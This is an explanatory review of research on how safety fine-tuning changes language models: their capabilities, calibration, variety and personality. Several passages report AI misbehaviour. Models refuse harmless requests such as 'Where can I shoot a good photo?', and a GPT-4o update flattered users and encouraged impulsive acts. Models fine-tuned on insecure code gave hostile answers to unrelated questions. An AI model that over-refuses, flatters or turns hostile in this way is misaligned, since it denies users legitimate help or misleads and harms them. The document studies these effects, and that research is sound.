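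To explain the differences between datasets, they calculated how much of each weight change lay in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for its tendency to weaken safety. It raised Llama's rating to 3.70, but its overlap score wasn't clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. With LoRA, the score didn't track harmfulness. None of these experiments tested the t⁴ law, which would require measuring damage at several points during training.

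A safety update could in principle drift into directions that arithmetic depends on, but this too is inferred from experiments on the reverse case. The first condition may also fit capabilities less well than safety. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing similar proportions elsewhere left its capabilities intact. If capabilities depend on more directions, and each is less sensitive, the same amount of drift may harm them less.

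### Does safety have directions of its own?

Safety training seems to move a model's weights in only a few directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that a single refusal example pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a whole batch of safety examples. But other capabilities might use those directions too.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each base model's weights with those of its aligned version and identified the dominant directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful responses, and measured how much of each update lay in those directions.

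For both kinds of update, the share of squared length in the dominant directions rose in proportion to the number of directions included, as it did for randomly chosen directions and as the null model predicts. But the part of the maths update in the dominant directions improved maths more than an equally long part in random directions, and the corresponding part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. A count of directions like k/n can therefore underestimate how much an update changes a model's behaviour.

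Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the dominant directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy on maths, and they found no choice of directions that removed only the harm.

Their most relevant comparison for safety fine-tuning used models they trained only on safe responses. The safety update's dominant directions overlapped more with the maths update's than with the harmful update's. In these models and in the ordinary aligned ones, every pair of updates overlapped more than random directions would.

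These results count against the idea that a large model keeps safety and maths in separate, unrelated directions. They don't show that safety training harms maths, because two tasks that use the same directions can help each other. The tests also covered only linear separation, and a model could still separate the tasks by responding differently to different prompts.

### When first-order predictions are reliable

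Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how well predictions made near the starting point hold over a whole training run. They used LoRA to teach new facts to models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and tracked 64 earlier facts in each experiment. For each earlier fact, they measured the margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely of three alternatives. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero.

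Before the main runs, Su and Zhang nudged the weights in eight directions, replayed the training and recorded how each margin changed. A linear model fitted to the results predicted the effects of other small nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions about forgetting based on this approach failed on new data. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on. Even random variation in a 40-step run could move the weights about ten times as far as the checked range.

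They could still use the measurements to bound the probability of forgetting. For each fact, let a be the distance from the margin to a boundary just above zero, and let R be a bound on how much the margin can shift because its sensitivity to weight changes varies during the run. If R is less than a, the bound is

exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

where V is the estimated variance of the margin due to random training steps and c is the most that one step can change it. For example, if a = 1, V = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the bound is 0.0001 for R = 0, 0.027 for R = 0.4 and 0.37 for R = 0.7. A fact can therefore have a comfortable margin at the start and still be at risk if the model's sensitivity changes enough.

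The bound formally covers only the linear approximation, so Su and Zhang tested it on real runs under 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. It held in all of them. A simpler version that set R to zero failed in 14, only on facts where R ≥ a. In 44,976 observations, no fact with R < a was forgotten.

These findings partly support both sides of the argument. Accurate local geometry wasn't enough to predict a full run, as Springer and colleagues' objection implies. But the linear approximation was reliable for facts whose sensitivity changed little compared with their margin. To be this reliable, the full bound had to be conservative. It could certify only 24% of the facts it was meant to cover, even though most of the others survived too.

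Larger models didn't consistently do better, though Su and Zhang didn't design the experiments to compare sizes. In new runs on invented facts, the bound certified 29% of facts in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 6% at 1.7 billion, 37% at 8 billion and 39% at 14 billion. The runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a more common optimiser for language models, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge's size after about ten steps.

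Su and Zhang studied facts, but the role of the margin suggests that a safety update is most likely to disturb behaviours where the model's top response is only slightly more probable than the alternative. If a model gives the right answer to an arithmetic problem a much higher probability than any wrong one, its answer can stay the same despite some change to the model. On a borderline request, where the model is almost equally likely to refuse or to answer, even a small overlap with the safety update could change the response.

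## How much do measured capabilities change after safety fine-tuning?

In recent experiments, benchmark scores have changed by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 60 points after safety fine-tuning. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests usually fall only slightly. The largest losses are on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning or follow detailed instructions. Several training methods prevent much of the loss. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, many of them already post-trained by their developers.

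Earlier results were mixed too. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported that training on human preferences lowered scores on several language benchmarks, and that mixing in pretraining data reduced these declines. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found almost no change on multiple-choice exam questions, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al.) reported that models that earned more reward from preference training forgot more of their earlier abilities. These three papers studied preference training in general. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) studied safety training specifically and found that it made reasoning models less accurate, especially when the training examples were short refusals.

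### Losses from ordinary safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained two open chatbots on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, each paired with a refusal. The models learned to imitate the refusals in the supervised runs, and to prefer them to unsafe answers in the runs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives some of the scores in percent.

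| Benchmark | Llama before | Supervised | DPO | Qwen before | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 44.8 | 90.5 | 63.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 |
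| Questions with altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

MMLU scores fell by at most five points, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, fell by up to 26. SimpleQA scores started very low and fell by more than half in every run.

Sun and colleagues summarise each run by its "average gain", the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test safety, so the average gain shouldn't be read as a measure of capability. Qwen's supervised run has an average gain of 33.9%, even though its scores fell on five of the six non-safety benchmarks and didn't change on the sixth. About 30 of those 33.9 points come from one safety test, where the refusal rate rose from 16% to 64%.

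A small loss of capability can also mean that the safety training did very little. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to prefer safe responses. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 75.4% to 62.6%, while Qwen's fell only from 81.7% to 80.7%. But Llama's rate of harmful responses on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, also fell from 34% to 15%. Qwen's fell only from 42% to 41%, and Qwen got worse on another safety test.

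The order of the two models reversed with W-DOOR, a different method that trains a model on safe responses while making harmful ones less likely. Qwen's harmful responses on SORRY-Bench fell to 15% and its GSM8K accuracy to 57.9%, while Llama's fell only to 30% and 71.1%. The DPO results therefore don't establish that Qwen is the more robust model. With both methods, the model whose safety changed more also lost more maths accuracy.

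Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the largest losses in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 26.8% on harder maths problems, but its MMLU score fell by less than one point. Llama-3.1-8B lost 67 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU.

Some of the models' answers suggest why the two benchmarks differ so much. One problem was to find the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20% fewer. The fine-tuned model skipped the working and answered 66 instead of 81. It answered another problem correctly, also without working. Cai and colleagues' MMLU prompts required only the letter of the correct choice, so a model that had stopped writing out its steps would lose little there. Part of the drop in maths may therefore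 be a change in behaviour rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. Cai and colleagues also found that the model refused some harmless problems.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and ORPO, which combines imitation with preference training. On Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject jailbreaks succeeded 34% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 7% with reasoning and 1% with ORPO, while accuracy on 200 MMLU questions was 35.5%, 31.5% and 28.5%. With so few questions, chance could explain a seven-point gap. The gaps were wider on Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy was 53–55% after ordinary fine-tuning, 40–44% with reasoning and 45–47% with ORPO. In both models, the two methods that resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary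 fine-tuning had lower MMLU scores. But ORPO was trained on 11,179 pairs of responses to safety prompts, whereas four-fifths of the supervised examples were harmless instructions, so its lower scores may come from the data as much as from the method.

### Projecting updates away from capabilities

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent these losses by removing the part of each safety update that would affect general capabilities. Their method, OGPSA, relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way. OGPSA changes this as follows:

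1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each of two small reference sets, one with 200 helpful answers and one with 200 truthful ones.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂.
3. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract its components along the reference directions, leaving g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.
4. Move the weights against what remains.
5. Recompute the reference directions every 5 steps in DPO, or every 30 in supervised training.

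Suppose a model has two weights, the only reference direction is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The projected gradient is (0, 4). A small step along it leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order, which means ignoring terms that shrink faster than the step. Safety also improves more slowly, since for a small learning rate η the safety loss falls by 16η instead of 25η. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction of the same length lowers the safety loss faster without changing the reference losses to first order. The projection removes components that would have improved the reference tasks as well as those that would have harmed them.

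The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across the six benchmarks Sun and colleagues use for general capabilities, calculated from their scores.

| Model and training | Ordinary | LoRA | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | −2.3 | −3.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama, DPO | −9.0 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | −6.3 | −16.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, supervised | −3.3 | −4.5 | −1.2 |
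| Qwen, DPO | −1.7 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, supervised then DPO | −5.1 | −14.1 | −1.9 |

Projection removed more than 60% of the average loss in every case, but some of this improvement came with reduced safety. With DPO, projection lowered Llama's StrongReject score from 97.7% under ordinary training to 85.9%, but raised Qwen's from 63.6% to 72.6%, so the smaller losses don't simply reflect weaker safety training.

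Projection worked better when Sun and colleagues refreshed the reference directions during training. After supervised training, Qwen scored 0.8% on SimpleQA without projection, 1.0% with directions computed only once, and 3.6% with directions refreshed every 30 steps. This fits the objection from Springer and colleagues that an update which doesn't affect a capability at first may affect it later.

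Niu and colleagues use projection in reinforcement learning, and base it on a model's internal inputs instead of its loss gradients. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies its input, a list of numbers from earlier in the network. Their method, NSPO, first runs 1,000 general prompts on common sense, maths and code through the original model and records the inputs to each matrix. It then finds the directions in which those inputs are almost zero, and restricts safety training to changes that act only on those directions.

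For example, suppose one part of a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero on every general prompt but not on harmful ones. Training can then change w₂ by any amount, which changes the output on harmful prompts but leaves the output on the recorded general prompts exactly the same. In practice, the inputs are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so NSPO uses a small threshold, and the protection is approximate. If harmful prompts differed from general ones only in x₁, this method could not change the output on harmful prompts.

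NSPO reduced harmful responses on SORRY-Bench from 34% to 17% for Llama and from 42% to 20% for Qwen. GSM8K accuracy rose slightly in both. Across seven capability benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, and every other drop was below one point. Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning without projection. Without any constraint, the models became safe but lost a good deal of general capability. With the usual KL penalty, they kept their capabilities, but the safety gains were much smaller.

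### Training fewer weights

LoRA changes little of the model, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments it reduced capabilities more than full fine-tuning did in five of the six comparisons. One reason may be the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, a hundred times the rate they report for full fine-tuning. *CapTrack* varied the rank of the LoRA additions while training models on legal text. Models trained with higher ranks learned more law and forgot more of everything else. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models led to the same trade-off. Lowering the rank and averaging the weights both limit the whole update, including the part the developer wants.

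Cai and colleagues instead choose which parts of the network to train. Their method, CAST, works on attention heads, the components that select information from earlier in the text. It gives each head a conflict score made of two factors:

conflict = (1 − cos θ)/2 × exp(general rank − safety rank)

Here θ is the angle between the head's gradients for safety and for general tasks, so the first factor is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For the second factor, Cai and colleagues switch off each head, measure how much general accuracy and refusals change, and rank all heads from 0 to 1 on both measures. A head with cos θ = −0.5, a general rank of 0.9 and a safety rank of 0.2 scores 0.75 × 2.01 = 1.51. If the cosine is +0.5 and the ranks are swapped, the score is 0.12. CAST trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores.

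The table gives averages over four general benchmarks and three safety benchmarks. All the training runs used LoRA and the same data.

| Heads trained | Llama general | Llama safety | Qwen general | Qwen safety | Mistral general | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
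| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

The results of Cai and colleagues only partly support their view that the loss of capability comes mainly from a small group of high-conflict heads. Training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them recovered 21 points of general capability on Llama and Qwen and 5 on Mistral. Choosing the lowest-conflict quarter added only 2 to 4 points more. Conflict scores are better at identifying heads to avoid, because training the highest-conflict quarter did far more damage than training a random quarter on Qwen and Mistral, though the choice made little difference on Llama.

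They also combined training on all heads with PCGrad, an older method that projects away the conflicting part of a gradient. This raised Llama's general average from 36.8 to 59.7 and barely changed its safety score (from 90.6 to 89.8). Qwen's general average rose from 49.9 to 74.1, but its safety score fell from 88.7 to 77.0.

### What the protection covers

The Llama result with PCGrad is good evidence that ordinary safety training interfered with other capabilities, and that much of this interference was avoidable. Both runs used the same model, safety data and trainable heads, and they reached nearly the same level of safety. The network therefore had enough shared weights to become safer without losing so much of its other capabilities, but nothing in ordinary training steered it towards a solution that did both.

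The mathematical guarantees cover only the reference data. OGPSA protects the losses on its reference sets, to first order, and NSPO protects the outputs on its recorded inputs. If a developer leaves Portuguese out of the reference data, neither method guarantees that the model's Portuguese will be preserved. In practice, the protection often extends beyond the reference data. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 maths problems, Qwen scored 3.4% instead of 0.8% on SimpleQA after supervised training, and 60.6% instead of 57.3% on IFEval. Niu and colleagues found that reference prompts from code alone preserved maths about as well as maths prompts did.

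Maths problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA asks about, so they probably did not protect those facts individually. They may have preserved something more general, such as the model's readiness to attempt an answer. The extra protection did little for Qwen's AdvGLUE score, which fell from 77.6% to 69.5% in ordinary supervised training and stayed below 70% with either choice of reference data.

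### Model size

If the argument from size is right, larger models should lose less. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the same safety data. After supervised training, the largest model lost the most, with IFEval scores falling by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. After DPO, the losses shrank with size, from 6.5 points to 2.2 to 1.1.

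*CapTrack* covers a wider range, with seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters and 28 benchmarks, and finds no consistent link between size and forgetting. Forgetting did depend on size for some capabilities; for example, smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources. But size made no consistent difference on multilingual tasks, where the losses were among the largest. Model family mattered more. After supervised training on legal data, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4% in Llama models and 11% in Gemma models but stayed stable in Qwen models. Because the models were trained on law or medicine rather than refusals, the results are only indirect evidence about safety training, but they do count against relying on size alone to prevent forgetting.

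### Alignment data during pretraining

Developers can also add alignment data before post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's pretraining text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents.

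This experiment comes closer than the others to the comparison in Chen and Gao's theorem, because it compares training that includes one kind of data throughout with training that leaves it out. Including the documents reduced capabilities modestly. After identical post-training, the average over seven benchmarks was 45% with the documents and 49% without them. Two reasoning benchmarks fell by 11 points each, while instruction following didn't change. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the average by two points, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%.

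Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, which is reasonable for the average score but less so for individual benchmarks. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they don't know how much scores vary by chance, and the order of the training data also differed between some runs. They also note that earlier researchers had tuned the ordinary pretraining text for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores.

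### Why the results disagree

Two of these experiments trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with supervised learning on 10,000 examples, and then tested it on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues' model scored 89.6%, while Cai and colleagues' scored 24.2%. The experiments differed in almost every other way. Sun and colleagues trained only on refusals and updated all the weights. Cai and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless prompts, used LoRA and set a higher learning rate. No experiment varies these choices one at a time, so we don't know which of them lowered the score.

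The style of the safety data can matter as much as the amount. Sun and colleagues also tested STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it responds. It lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64% to 27%, a much larger drop than training on plain refusals caused, perhaps because the added reasoning breaks instructions about length or format. But in models that already reasoned at length, Huang and colleagues found that short refusals did more harm than safety examples with reasoning. A model may lose the most capability when the safety examples are in a style unlike its own.

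Training methods do not rank consistently by how much they reduce capabilities. In *CapTrack*, supervised training reduced scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7% under matched conditions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DPO reduced capabilities less than supervised training did on Qwen, but almost four times as much on Llama. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities well when it taught new skills, but Niu and colleagues found that unconstrained reinforcement learning for safety did not preserve them well.

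Finally, a developer can reach very different conclusions by choosing different benchmarks. In *CapTrack*, legal training slightly raised an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on a knowledge test and on IFEval but lowered its multilingual score by 16%. Most of these experiments also trained on safety prompts alone or on an even mixture of safety and other data, whereas safety examples were only a small part of the training data for Reflection's safety teacher. The results are therefore better evidence of what safety training can do to a model than of what it usually does to a commercial one.

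## Which behaviours change that safety fine-tuning did not target?

Safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests and change which moral views it endorses. Post-training can also make models overconfident, more flattering or less varied in their answers, but the evidence links those changes mainly to general preference training. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests often stay almost the same while these behaviours change.

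### Refusing harmless requests

"Where can I shoot a good photo?" is a harmless question, but the word "shoot" often appears in harmful ones. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in this way and measures how many a model answers.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked in the safety data for the cause of over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts with safe responses. Most safe responses in their source data open with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. They kept the prompts the same and trained separate models on the refusal alone, the explanation alone, or both. The table gives results in percent for two of the models. The harmful prompts in the table come from a separate test,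 and the capability score is an average over six benchmarks.

| Safety responses | Llama: harmless answered | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: capability | Mistral: harmless answered | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 39 | 2 | 54.1 | 49 | 0 | 47.1 |
| Refusal only | 48 | 2 | 53.9 | 56 | 1 | 46.2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 | 53.3 | 75 | 6 | 47.7 |

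Leaving out the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts Llama answered from 39% to 71%, but its average capability score changed by less than a point. A developer who looked only at that average would see three nearly identical models. The capability scores compare the three formats with one another, not with the model before safety training, so they don't measure the alignment tax. Leaving out the stock refusal also made both models slightly less safe, since they answered more of the harmful prompts.

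Using a fixed opening seems to matter more than what the opening means. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. It answered 55% when they used 15 differently worded refusals with the explanation, and 80%, the best result, when the explanations named the requested action.

Kim and Kim also examined which words in a harmless prompt most affected how sure Llama was of its first word. After training on refusals with explanations, the most influential words were risky-looking ones in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts and words central to the question's meaning in only 7. After training on explanations alone, they were central to the meaning in 78. A stock refusal opening gives the model the same first words to produce for every harmful prompt, and a few alarming words are enough to predict when to produce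 them.

A further experiment added the refusal only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless prompts containing it that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for harmless prompts about drugs or stealing stayed the same. The pattern was less clear for "money", where the share fell from 60% to 36% but also fell to 42% when the refusal was paired with any of the other words. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

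The safety data caused these differences, because everything else in training was the same. The tasks also did not conflict, since the prompt contains all the information a model needs to distinguish blowing up a balloon from blowing up a house. But a model that has learned to rely on "blow up" as a sign of a harmful request may incur very little extra training loss if few of its ordinary examples use such words harmlessly.

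### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, post-training raised this error from 0.007 to 0.074 on a subset of MMLU, although it barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice exams. The post-training rewarded both responses that people preferred and correct refusals, so this result doesn't show how much the safety part contributed.

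Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned LLMs*, attribute such overconfidence to preference training, which tends to concentrate probability on one option. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and a model assigns them those probabilities. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so training on reward alone pushes the model's confidence in A towards 100%. The same effect would make a chatbot refuse every time when raters prefer refusal only 60% of the time.

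The usual KL penalty limits this effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best probability for each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(average reward / β)

For β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, which makes the model 92% confident in A. A is still its most likely answer and is still right 60% of the time, so an accuracy test would show no change.

The same formula predicts a loss of variety. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways to open a story. If raters slightly prefer one, giving it a reward 0.2 higher than the others, its share of stories rises from 10% to 45%. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that reinforcement learning from preferences produced much less varied responses than supervised fine-tuning. The models were trained to summarise and to follow general instructions,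 so safety data did not cause the loss.

But repetitive safety data may have a similar effect. For *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 example refusals for people in crisis or at risk of harming others, and paired them with 8,019 prompts, an average of more than 500 prompts per refusal. After training on most of these pairs, a 27-billion-parameter model refused and suggested outside help almost every time, but its responses were less relevant to what the person had written. Barmina and colleagues recommend more diverse data so that models don't apply the interventions "schematically". They didn't measure how varied the responses were, so the link to the loss of diversity is only suggestive.

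### Personality

Harmless data can change a model's personality too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tasks such as grade-school maths and legal questions, using six training objectives with the same LoRA settings. They measured how often each model gave answers typical of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

With up to 50,000 tokens of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave more of these answers after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, but neither supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty nor ORPO caused a detectable change. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity, gender bias and emotional understanding stayed broadly stable under most objectives, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the increase.

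The supervised training that caused drift used maths problems with correct solutions, not safety data. The preference methods had some safety information because their rejected examples included unsafe responses. The model still drifted after DPO, though not after ORPO, so including such examples didn't by itself prevent drift. It's unclear why the KL penalty worked so well, given that its coefficient was only 0.001. The test measures which statements a model endorses, which may differ from how it treats a user.

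### Flattery and goblins in deployed models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

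OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The second case began with a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

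The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. Some of the model's responses that mentioned goblins entered the supervised training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

The first case was general preference training and the second was training for a style, so neither involved safety fine-tuning. But the goblin case is a useful test of the idea that tasks won't interfere if the prompt reveals which task applies. The prompt revealed when to be nerdy, and the habit still spread to other prompts. The model also needs training that teaches it to behave differently under other prompts, which a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt doesn't provide.

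### Bad code and broad misalignment

The best-known example of a narrow dataset changing unrelated behaviour is emergent misalignment, which *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) first described. The later journal paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment on the vulnerabilities. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

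It also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, though. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

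Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others. One learned to write secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. The third learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None showed similar broad misalignment. They infer that the apparent intent behind the responses matters, not just their content. The contrast doesn't appear in every model. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kinds of data, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

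These experiments show that a few thousand examples from one domain can shift behaviour in many others. They don't show that safety data do so, because the training examples were bad ones, and the model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. The evidence about harmless data is weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which GPT-4o became mildly misaligned, and slightly incoherent, after only 5 to 10 steps of training on benign text written by people.

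### Narrow training on good behaviour

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in the opposite direction. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

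Del Pinal and colleagues had another model write the safety responses by revising unsafe ones to fit one of four short constitutions. One constitution was based on consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, another on deontology, which judges them by moral rules, and a third on virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth required the model to serve and defer to humans. All four versions used the same harmful prompts.

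Training on one category of harm made the model safer in others. Even the least successful single-category model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often on HarmBench, a broad set of harmful requests. The improvement extended to categories that Del Pinal and colleagues had filtered out of the training data, such as weapons for the models trained on harassment. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well.

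The models also answered whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethics. After training on consequentialist responses, models agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones. Training on deontological responses had the opposite effect. The narrow models showed these shifts too, although less sharply in the consequentialist case. So models that had learned to refuse the same requests differed in the general moral views they stated.

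This is the most direct evidence here that training on safety data can change behaviour it didn't target. However, the constitutions deliberately put a moral theory into the responses, and refusals written without one might change a model's views less. A small model with no earlier safety training may also be easier to shift than a commercial model. Still, any explanation of why a request is wrong has to give some reason, and developers can't assume that the model will apply that reason only to the requests in the safety data.

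### Shared traits and spare capacity

Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so that training which strengthens a feature for one task strengthens it for all of them. The persona selection model, which Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test, describes this in terms of characters. It holds that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, whose traits appear in every conversation. A model trained on insecure code passed off as help may shift towards a malicious character, and a model trained on considerate refusals may shift towards a careful one.

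Unlike competition for capacity, this kind of interaction can occur in a model with weights to spare. Suppose a chatbot's recklessness in domain d is

3z + a_d

where z is a general trait and a_d is a separate adjustment for each domain. All the weights start at zero, and we train only on reckless medical advice until recklessness in medicine reaches 1. The model could learn this by setting the medical adjustment to 1 and leaving everything else alone. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, and z has three times the influence. Training therefore ends at z = 0.3 with a medical adjustment of 0.1, and recklessness in every other domain rises to 0.9.

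The chatbot had enough capacity for a narrow solution, since every domain had its own weight, so adding more such weights wouldn't change the result. Adding an example from another domain does help. If we also train on cooking advice with a recklessness of zero, the trait rises less, and recklessness in domains without examples falls from 0.9 to 0.47. This fits a result that Betley and colleagues cite, in which insecure code caused broad misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of a mixture with harmless examples.

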